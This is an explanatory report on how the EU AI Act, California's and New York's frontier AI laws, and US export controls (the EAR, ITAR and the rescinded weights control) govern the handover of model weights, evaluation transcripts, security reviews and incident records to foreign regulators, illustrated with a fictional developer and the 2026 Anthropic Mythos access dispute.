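# Limits on sharing frontier AI model information with foreign regulators under security and data laws

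## What regulators can ask for and what the documents contain

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Laws passed in the European Union, California and New York require these companies to tell a public authority how they assess the dangers of their models and what has gone wrong with those models. In the EU, the authority may also demand to test a model.

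Other laws restrict what a company may send abroad or show to a foreign official. The United States controls exports of software and technical knowledge with military uses, and it punishes the disclosure of state secrets. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits transfers of personal data to other countries. China requires approval before certain data and technologies leave the country. A single safety file can contain all of these kinds of information. A developer in San Francisco that sends such a file to regulators in Brussels is giving technical information to a foreign government, and so is a developer in Paris or Hangzhou that reports to New York. Whether this causes a legal problem depends on what the authority can ask for and what the file contains.

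### The EU's duties and powers

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers ("providers") of general-purpose models. Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation on each model and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the contents of the standard documentation form, which include the model's architecture and size, its training method, the sources and volume of its data, and the energy and computing power used.

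Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and large enough to affect the whole EU market. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the EU's guidance on these duties, assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under them. The drafters' opening statement also cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

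These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and two of those powers are relevant here.

The Commission's milder power is to request information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lets it request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. There is no fixed list of this additional information, so the only limit is that the Commission must need it. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose,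 specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

The stronger power is to evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows this if the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient to assess compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives. The Commission may then appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 sets no condition on their nationality, which matters because some export restrictions depend on the nationality of the person who sees the information.

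The Commission may request access to a model for an evaluation "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is a connection through which outside software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs, while the model stays on the developer's computers. Source code is the human-readable text of the programs that train and run the model. The article does not mention weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture make up the working model. A broad reading of "further appropriate technical means" would include weights. A narrow reading would exclude them, on the ground that lawmakers named source code as the one especially sensitive item they wanted. The broad reading seems possible but hard to use in practice, since the Commission must give its purpose and reasons in every request and would have to explain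 why testing through an API or on the developer's premises could not serve the same purpose. The Commission must also set out the detailed arrangements for evaluations in separate implementing acts, which could narrow the question.

Neither article makes an exception for information that another country's law restricts. A provider that receives a valid request has to supply the information requested.

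### What California and New York receive

American state laws require much less. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law of its kind. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Much of it requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model on their websites.

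Two kinds of document go to the state itself, through the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The first is a report of a critical safety incident, due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The second is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, for example to write code or do research. Internal use can involve models that the public has never seen. According to the bill's official digest, reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters, the bill provides for a confidential channel for these summaries and exempts both kinds of document from the state's public records law.

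New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed one version in 2025 and then replaced it, so older summaries still give superseded terms, such as fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The receiving agency is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

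The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, if they are developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The codified reporting rules, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), require developers to report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred or having good reason to believe it did. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form has four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal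 use of a model. Large developers must also send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with DIGIT and renew it every two years. For a privately held company, the statement must list everyone who owns five percent or more, including former owners from the preceding five years. DIGIT may add reporting requirements by regulation, for instance on what a developer learned after an incident.

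Neither state can demand weights, source code or access to a model under these laws. An incident report of a few sentences will rarely contain anything an export authority would want to stop. A foreign government might notice, however, that the New York law lets DIGIT pass incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the text does not limit these to American ones.

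Congress could still override both laws, which is known as federal pre-emption. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a text that would also displace state AI laws. New York still opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, as starting in 2027. Even without pre-emption, the RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept compliance with federal incident rules that are at least as strict, provided it gets copies of the reports at the same time as the federal authorities.

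### Inside a Model Report

The most informative document in any of these regimes is the Model Report, which the AI Act does not mention by name. It comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code of July 2025 that developers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties. Under the Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), developers that sign promise to give the AI Office two main documents. The Framework describes the company's general procedures for managing risk, and the Model Report applies them to a particular model. The AI Office must have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security laws require them. Signing does not prove compliance. A company that does not sign may show compliance in another way, and the AI Office can then use Article 91 to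 ask it for much the same information.

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the chapter set out the contents of the Model Report. The report opens with a high-level description of the model's architecture, capabilities, training and expected use. It also includes the model's specification (the principles it should follow and the topics it should refuse) and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any user input).

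The developer must then justify the release by explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that judgement would fail, and how it reached its decision. It must also say whether input from outside actors, which under the Code expressly include governments, informed the decision. A company that delayed a release because of a warning from an intelligence agency would have to work out how much of this it could write down.

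The longest part, under Measure 7.3, documents the risks and the defences. The developer supplies all results of evaluations that bear on systemic risk, with the tasks, the scoring and the techniques it used to bring out the model's full abilities. It compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. For each relevant evaluation it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office may ask for more. It must also include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. This second requirement matters more because random samples from a test of hacking skills may all show failed attempts, while a transcript that changed the company's view of the danger probably shows a successful attack.

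The same measure covers security. The developer states which attackers it means to withstand, describes all the protections it has put in place and explains any departure from the Code's list. It also outlines the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. Under Measure 7.4, it attaches available reports by outside evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

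Measure 7.5 requires the developer to give the AI Office the information it needs about material changes in the risk landscape that reach beyond one model. The Code's examples include scaling laws (regular relationships between the resources put into a model and its performance) that suggest new ways to improve capabilities, architectures that materially improve computational efficiency, and training techniques that make it easier to spread training over many sites. Engineers would consider such information trade secrets, and an export control official might well classify it as "technology" under export control rules.

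The Model Report needs only a "high-level" description of the model's architecture and, if the architecture is new, a "summary" of its characteristics. Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep more instructive documents for at least ten years and provide them if the AI Office asks. These describe in detail the architecture, the evaluations, the safety measures and how the model fits into larger systems. Even a short summary can help a competitor, though, if it reveals which of several untested ideas worked.

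For its most capable models, a developer must also update the Model Report, normally at least every six months and earlier if something undermines the original justification. The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days of the company's final approval. At release, a developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must contain the reasons for release and the material changes to the risk landscape, so it may include the efficiency techniques. A developer that needs permission from its own government must get it in time to meet these deadlines.

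Incident reports have even shorter deadlines. Under the version of the Code that the Future of Life Institute publishes, the first report is due within two days if the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. Later reports can add the analysis of causes, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

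The EU and New York define an incident differently. In New York, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a model but had not yet done anything with it, the theft would require a report to the EU within five days but, under New York's definition, no report to DIGIT.

### Six kinds of model information

Export controls, secrecy laws and data protection laws apply to particular pieces of information, whatever the document containing them is called. Sorting the material by kind of information is therefore more useful than sorting it by type of document.

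| Kind | What it is | Who asks for it | Why another government might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and source code | The learned numbers that make up the working model, and the programs that train and run it | The Commission under Article 92, which names source code but not weights | Whoever holds a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on |
| Access to a running model | A connection for sending inputs to a model that stays on the developer's computers | The Commission and its experts under Article 92; independent evaluators under the Code | A tester abroad could draw attack code or weapons knowledge out of it |
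| Technical descriptions | Documents on architecture, training methods and gains in efficiency | The AI Office, through the Model Report and on request | They could help a foreign competitor or army to build a similar model |
| Evaluation results and transcripts | Test scores, and the inputs and outputs behind them | The AI Office in detail; California and New York in summary, for internal use | They may contain dangerous detail, or findings from tests with a security agency |
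| Security measures | Accounts of how the developer guards the model, with outside reviews | The AI Office, through the Model Report | A spy or thief could use them to plan a break-in |
| Incident records | Reports on harm or near-harm, with causes and logs | The AI Office, California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT | They may name users and victims, or reveal flaws that nobody has repaired |

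The Future of Life Institute's overview notes that signatories of the Code also promise a sufficient number of independent outside evaluators free access to running models, including versions with minimal safety restrictions. Developers may grant this access through an API, on their own premises or on special hardware. These evaluators may be university groups or small companies in other countries, so a government worried about foreign access has as much reason to look at them as at the Commission's staff.

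These categories overlap. A transcript can explain a training method, and an incident record about stolen weights will describe the security that failed. The developer then has to check the specific passage and may find that two laws apply to one page.

### An example file

Suppose that a fictional developer, Tamarack, has its headquarters in San Francisco, an office in New York and a subsidiary in Dublin through which it sells to European customers. It has signed the Code of Practice. Its newest model, Tamarack 3, is large enough to fall under all three laws, and the company's file on it contains one item of each kind:

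1. The weights of Tamarack 3 and the source code that trains and runs it.
2. A login for outside testers to a version of the model without its usual refusals and filters.
3. A forty-page description of the architecture, including a new design that cuts the computing power needed for training by almost a third.
4. Results and transcripts from an evaluation of hacking skills, part of which Tamarack designed with a US government agency under a confidentiality agreement. In one transcript the model finds an unknown flaw in software that controls electricity substations and writes a working attack.
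5. A description of how Tamarack protects the weights, with an outside reviewer's report on a weakness that the company has not yet fixed.
6. A record of an incident in which a customer in Lyon used the model to break into a hospital's network. It includes the customer's name and conversations, which Tamarack stores in Dublin.

The AI Office would routinely receive parts of items 3, 4 and 5 through the Model Report. These would almost certainly include the substation transcript, because it helps explain a serious risk. The office would receive the full architecture description only on request. If the hospital break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report on item 6 is due within five days. The Commission could obtain the login and the source code only by opening an evaluation under Article 92.

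New York would receive very little of this. The Lyon incident would count as a critical safety incident there only if it met the law's threshold for catastrophic harm by contributing to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. DIGIT would get a quarterly summary of risks from Tamarack's own use of the model and the names of the company's larger shareholders.

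If Tamarack were headquartered in Paris or Hangzhou, the six items would be the same, but a different government would have the first claim to restrict them.

A genuine conflict exists only when no lawful act satisfies both governments' demands. If Tamarack needs an American licence to send the architecture description to Brussels and can get one before the Commission's deadline, it faces delay and paperwork but can satisfy both governments. It can also satisfy both if the Commission's experts are willing to read the document in San Francisco and American law allows them to. The conflict becomes genuine if Washington refuses to allow any form of disclosure while the Commission lawfully insists on the full text.

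## When handing over model information is an export under US law

Whether Tamarack needs an American licence before it sends its file to Brussels depends mainly on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These are the US Commerce Department's rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, written and enforced by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They contain no general exception for regulators. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, a person who complies with foreign law "is not relieved of the responsibility of complying with U.S. laws", so a lawful request from the Commission is no defence under US law. Under the same section, complying with the EAR does not excuse a breach of foreign law.

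Tamarack needs a licence only if the information is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the handover counts as an export, the item's classification requires a licence for the destination country, and no exception applies. A lawyer's warning that a document is "subject to the EAR" covers only the first of these conditions. Much of what American companies send to Europe is subject to the EAR but needs no licence.

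### What the regulations cover

The EAR apply to everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products with controlled American content. They normally cover foreign technology mixed with controlled American technology when the American share exceeds 25 percent of the value, or 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations. They plainly cover Tamarack's documents in San Francisco. They would also cover a French developer's incident report once it reached DIGIT in New York, because it would then be in the United States, and sending any technical content back to Paris would technically be an export.

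The regulations divide items into commodities (physical goods), software and technology. Software is a set of programs fixed in some medium, either as source code or as object code, the version that machines execute. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), defines technology as information "necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, or refurbishing" of an item. The information can take any form, including a conversation or a drawing.

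Information that does not meet this definition is outside the EAR. Tamarack's explanation of why it judged the risks acceptable is almost certainly outside. A table of test scores probably is too. The scores may help engineers develop the next model, but the definition covers only necessary information, and nobody needs the scores to build or operate anything.

The government's control list generally controls only the technology "required" for a listed item, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In the bureau's example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A factory can reach only 399 MHz with methods A, B and C, but can reach 400 MHz or more by adding D and E. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though the factory uses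 all five methods to make the controlled product.

AI models fit this scheme badly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) objects that a model can be technology only in relation to some other item that it helps people to develop, produce or use. A general-purpose model is not obviously tied to any such item. The definition of technology lists "models" among the forms it can take, but that word was there by 1996, long before anyone had systems like Tamarack 3 in mind.

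Handing over model weights is more likely to count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models, treats access to weights as probably a release of technology. One could also classify weights as software close to object code, because a machine runs them and no human can read them. The classification affects inspections in the United States, where the rule on disclosures to foreigners covers technology and source code but exempts object code.

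Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once its owner has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is therefore outside the EAR. Tamarack can also send the AI Office anything already in its public reports under California's law, but a confidential filing with the office does not count as publication. According to the Harvard Law Review, even a closed model in wide public use could plausibly count as published software. That seems a stretch, because customers of a closed model receive its answers, not the software.

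Two less familiar exclusions may also help. The EAR exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions", which could cover part of the high-level description at the front of a Model Report, though not a secret design. They also exclude unlisted technology that a company releases for a "standards-related activity", such as applying a published standard or assessing conformity with it. The regulations define a standard broadly, as a document that provides rules or guidelines for products or related processes "for common and repeated use". A lawyer might make the bold argument that the Code of Practice is such a document and that a Model Report applies it.

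Unlisted technology can normally be sent to Brussels without a licence anyway, so that argument would matter mainly if BIS sent Tamarack an is-informed letter. This is a written notice to one company that it now needs a licence for exports that didn't require one before. BIS can use such a letter only for items subject to the EAR, so the letter couldn't cover anything within an exclusion.

### Exports with and without a shipment

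The basic definition of an export covers an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". An email to the AI Office is an export, and a Tamarack engineer who carries the architecture description to Brussels on a laptop is also exporting it.

A deemed export takes place inside the United States, when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person there. The rule exempts object code. The regulations treat the release as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can be a release, and so can a "visual or other inspection" that reveals the technology. If a Romanian expert working for the Commission reads the architecture description in Tamarack's San Francisco office, Tamarack has exported it to Romania. The EAR therefore apply even if the company keeps the document and invites inspectors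 to the United States to read it.

Watching a system at work may not count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016) issued the rule that contains the present definitions of export and release. Harvard Law Review recounts that BIS explained at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. An expert who watches Tamarack 3 answer questions learns the answers but very little about the system's design.

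The rules still apply after the information arrives. Showing technology subject to the EAR to a person from a third country in Brussels is a deemed reexport to that person's country. An exemption removes most of the difficulty this would cause for the Commission, whose staff come from all over the EU. There is no deemed reexport if the recipient organisation may lawfully hold the technology and knows that the person's country could have received it without an individual licence. Article 92 does not exclude outside experts with Chinese or Russian citizenship, and showing them technology on the control list could still cause a problem.

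Storing model information abroad is not always an export. The EAR exempt unclassified technology and software secured with end-to-end encryption of an approved standard, as long as no third party has the means to decrypt it and the owner does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. Tamarack could therefore keep a copy of its weights, encrypted this way, on a server in Brussels without exporting them. If it then knowingly gave the Commission the decryption key, it would need the same authorisation as it would to export the weights themselves.

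### The control on weights and its repeal

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and lists the reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99. An EAR99 item can normally go to an EU country without a licence, unless the recipient or intended use is prohibited.

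In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added an export control entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, through its AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the entry covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The law firm King & Spalding noted that it excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS classified weights as technology, which the E in the number marks, rather than as software.

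The rule also covered weights produced outside the United States if the computers that produced them were subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced chips and equipment. It applied wherever the weights were going, even if someone had since fine-tuned them. A developer in Paris that trained on such chips would have had to check US export rules before sending its own weights to Brussels.

In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule but did not yet formally rescind it. The rule had taken effect on 13 January 2025, with a main compliance date of 15 May, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that on 13 May BIS "initiated" a rescission, told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice. Another law firm, Pillsbury, likewise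 describes the rescission as "planned". Harvard Law Review writes that the administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, but Mayer Brown, writing in June 2026, accurately describes a policy of not enforcing it. Part 734 still contained the provision on foreign weights on 7 April 2026, and the notice took eighteen months to arrive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026. The interim rule keeps a few of the 2025 provisions on chips but removes ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the repeal applies in the meantime. The weights control was valid but unenforced until November 2026.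 Closed weights are now EAR99 unless another entry describes them.

BIS could change this at short notice. The regulations have a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this category for models, with published technical thresholds that would apply to every developer.

### Testing a model over the internet

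A tester who queries a model through an API receives no weights or code. For years BIS did not regard this kind of service as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown also cites opinions from 2011 and 2014 and notes that all three remain on the agency's website. BIS also saw no export when foreigners remotely used software that a company ran on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, software licence key or controlled technology.

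The condition about keys could be a problem for Tamarack, because the EAR classify a software licence key in the same way as the software it unlocks. Tamarack's login for testers resembles such a key, since nobody can use the model without it. But the login gives access to a service that Tamarack itself runs. Almost every online service has a password, so if passwords counted as licence keys, the opinions would cover almost no online services.

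An agency can change its interpretation, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated access to two Anthropic models as an export. Mayer Brown supports the older view by citing the Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending that month. The bill would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, and the firm reasons that it would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, because legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already claims.

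The November 2026 rule also concerns remote access, but to chips. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the target as remote access to "chips and servers". "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

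BIS hopes the rule will stop such companies from training and running advanced models. But its summary of the changes contains no control on models or their use, and the most important change for models is the removal of the weights entry. The licence requirement applies to the hardware, so BIS did not have to redefine remote use as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it. The rule does not affect Commission staff who test Tamarack 3 on servers in California.

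### Whether the Commission is a "cooperating government"

If an item in the file does need a licence, Tamarack could look for a licence exception, and License Exception GOV seems the most relevant. It is set out in the eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and allows most exports to agencies of "cooperating governments" for their official use. These are "the national governments of countries listed in Country Group A:1", plus those of Singapore and Taiwan. The Commission is not a national government, so it does not qualify on these words alone.

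A note extends the term to civil intergovernmental organisations whose membership "is limited to national governments that are 'cooperating governments'". The European Space Agency is the example of a body that qualifies. The United Nations, the World Bank and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) do not, because some of their members are not cooperating governments. EASA is an EU agency, so its exclusion suggests that the Commission may not qualify either. But EASA also has members from outside the EU, such as Iceland and Liechtenstein, and one of those may be the reason it is excluded.

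The note probably does not cover the Commission. It would apply only if all 27 EU member states were in Country Group A:1, which broadly follows the membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international forum on export controls that Cyprus has never joined. It is also doubtful whether the EU is an "intergovernmental organization", because it can make law that binds its members.

Another paragraph of the exception supports this reading, since the drafters evidently named a European institution when they wanted to include one. It authorises shipments to the Safeguards Directorate of Euratom, the European nuclear community, in Luxembourg, but only of commodities and software for nuclear safeguards.

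Tamarack could use the exception to send a listed document to the Belgian government but not to the Commission, even though both are in Brussels. Belgian officials might need separate authorisation to pass it on, because a change of end user within one country is a "transfer (in-country)".

Even a national government could not receive everything under this exception, which leaves out encryption items, items controlled for nuclear non-proliferation reasons, the most sensitive military technologies and "cybersecurity items". The exception also does not expressly cover private experts working for a cooperating government, whereas its paragraph on US government agencies expressly covers some contractor staff. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) general conditions for exceptions, a company loses the use of an exception if BIS suspends or revokes its authorisation.

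The exception also offers a more promising route, because it covers exports that support a US government programme or arrangement with "a foreign government or international organization". The exporter must have a contract with the responsible US agency and that agency's written authorisation, and the items must not be subject to chemical or biological weapons controls. If the United States and the EU agreed to test frontier models together, much of Tamarack's file could be exported under this part of the exception.

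The section also authorises the release of technology about an inspection site to foreign inspectors from the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. This covers what inspectors see at the site and what people tell them, provided that business information stays confidential. There is no equivalent for inspectors of AI models.

### Weapons data and the model's own answers

The State Department has separate rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles on the US Munitions List and the "technical data" about them. Items under exclusive ITAR control are outside the EAR, so License Exception GOV does not apply to them. The ITAR have their own deemed export rule, which *Above EAR99*, a guide from the national laboratory Berkeley Lab, quotes as "releasing or otherwise transferring 'technical data' to a foreign person in the United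 States".

A description of a general-purpose model contains no technical data about weapons, but the record of a test in which the model helps design a missile guidance system might. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions, technical data about an ITAR component does not come under the EAR merely because someone developed it with equipment that is subject to the EAR. By the same logic, real missile data would remain under the ITAR even if an unlisted commercial model produced it. Nuclear technology has its own rules, which are best discussed with classified information.

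The EAR raise a similar question about biology and hacking. According to Harvard Law Review, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that an individual answer from a model could itself be "technology" if someone needs the information in it to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the dispute over whether using a model releases it, because the user clearly receives the answer.

A Harvard Law Review piece objects that the answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and that BIS does not count potential access as a release. This objection works well against a ban on logins but not for a transcript in a Model Report, because the text already exists, the developer has read it, and attaching it to a report for Brussels deliberately sends it abroad. It makes no difference that a machine wrote the text, because the definition of technology depends on the information's content, not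 its author.

The remaining question is whether the transcript contains anything on the control list. Many answers about biology repeat textbooks and open papers, and published information is not controlled. The difficult case is an answer that combines public facts into a working procedure that nobody has published. If the list controls the technology for the result, only the steps that take a reader past the controlled threshold are "required", like methods D and E in the regulation's example. In a twenty-page transcript, perhaps three lines correct the mistake that usually defeats amateurs, and those lines could be controlled technology while the rest is not. Finding them takes a biologist or lawyer who understands both the biology and the control list.

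### The example file

The table shows how the test applies to each item in Tamarack's file under the rules as of early December 2026, assuming Tamarack has received no is-informed letter.

| Item | Is giving it to the Commission an export? | Does it need a licence? | Settled or arguable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights and source code | Yes | Probably not, apart from any listed encryption code | The export is settled. Whether weights are technology or software is arguable |
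| 2. Login for testers | No, on the position BIS held from 2009 | No, on the same position | Arguable since June 2026 |
| 3. Architecture description | Yes | Probably not | The export is settled, and the classification is fairly safe |
| 4. Evaluation results and transcripts | Yes for technical transcripts; probably not for scores | Not for scores; possibly for the substation attack | Arguable for the transcript |
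| 5. Security description | Yes, where it contains technology | Probably not, apart from some encryption details | Mostly settled |
| 6. Incident record | Only for technical content of US origin | Not for the basic facts; possibly for attack code | Arguable for the conversations |

The most valuable items are the easiest to send. Tamarack can probably email the weights, which a thief would want most, to Brussels without US government approval, while a single transcript may need a licence. The control list describes technical functions, and since November none of its entries describes a frontier model as such. The removal of the weights entry also explains the result for the architecture description, because there is no longer a listed AI model for which the new design could be "required". The outside reviewer's report on an unfixed weakness is dangerous in the wrong hands, but that alone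 does not make it a listed item.

The substation transcript is the hardest part of the file, because a working attack is software as well as information. If the attack meets the definition of a cybersecurity item, Tamarack cannot use License Exception GOV, even to share it with a national government, and must either get a licence or qualify for the exception for cybersecurity items in section 740.22. Tamarack can ask BIS for an official classification, but would have to do so well before the model's release. Its confidentiality agreement with the US agency is a separate obstacle that an export licence would not remove.

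The login raises the same issue, because Tamarack is offering testers a version without refusals so that they can find out whether it will produce attacks. If Rozenshtein's argument is right, providing the login could be lawful even though some of the model's answers are unlicensed exports, and Tamarack would not know which ones until the model had sent them.

The first incident report to the AI Office needs little beyond dates, victims and harm, none of which are technology, so Tamarack can probably file it on time without including any attack code. The conversations can follow in a later report. They are in Dublin, but if the model wrote its answers on American servers, BIS could regard the technical parts as US-origin information and sending them to Brussels as a reexport.

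A Paris developer has much less to worry about now that the provision on foreign weights is gone. The EAR can still apply to American source code the developer uses, or to its own technology if controlled American technology accounts for more than a quarter of the value. The developer's own report on a model it built will rarely meet either condition.

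## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models and European access

As far as the public record shows, the US government has used export law to close a frontier model to foreign governments only once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models, and kept the requirement in force for 18 days. European officials had been asking for access to Anthropic's most capable model since the spring and got it in September, so the order explains only a small part of their wait.

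### Europe's wait for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave a preview version only to a group of mostly American companies and government agencies, so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase among the recipients. No EU body was included, and by 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting access.

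LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's dealings with governments, wrote to the Commission in May to offer the company's own cyber model. According to Schaefer, the plan covered the AI Office, European businesses and national governments, and included briefings from OpenAI's engineers.

Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May asking it to obtain access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for early testers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body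 Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

ENISA still could not use the model after this offer. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the two sides had to agree on "secure access" at the European end. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* adds that the EU had to set up the safeguards before anyone could log in.

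### Law, pressure and company policy

American law probably did not prevent European access during these months. The government was not enforcing the control on weights, and BIS had long held that remote use of a model was not an export. OpenAI's offer to Brussels fits that reading, as does Anthropic's decision to let the UK government's AI Security Institute test Mythos, reported in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Is-informed letters are confidential, so an earlier one could have gone unnoticed. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

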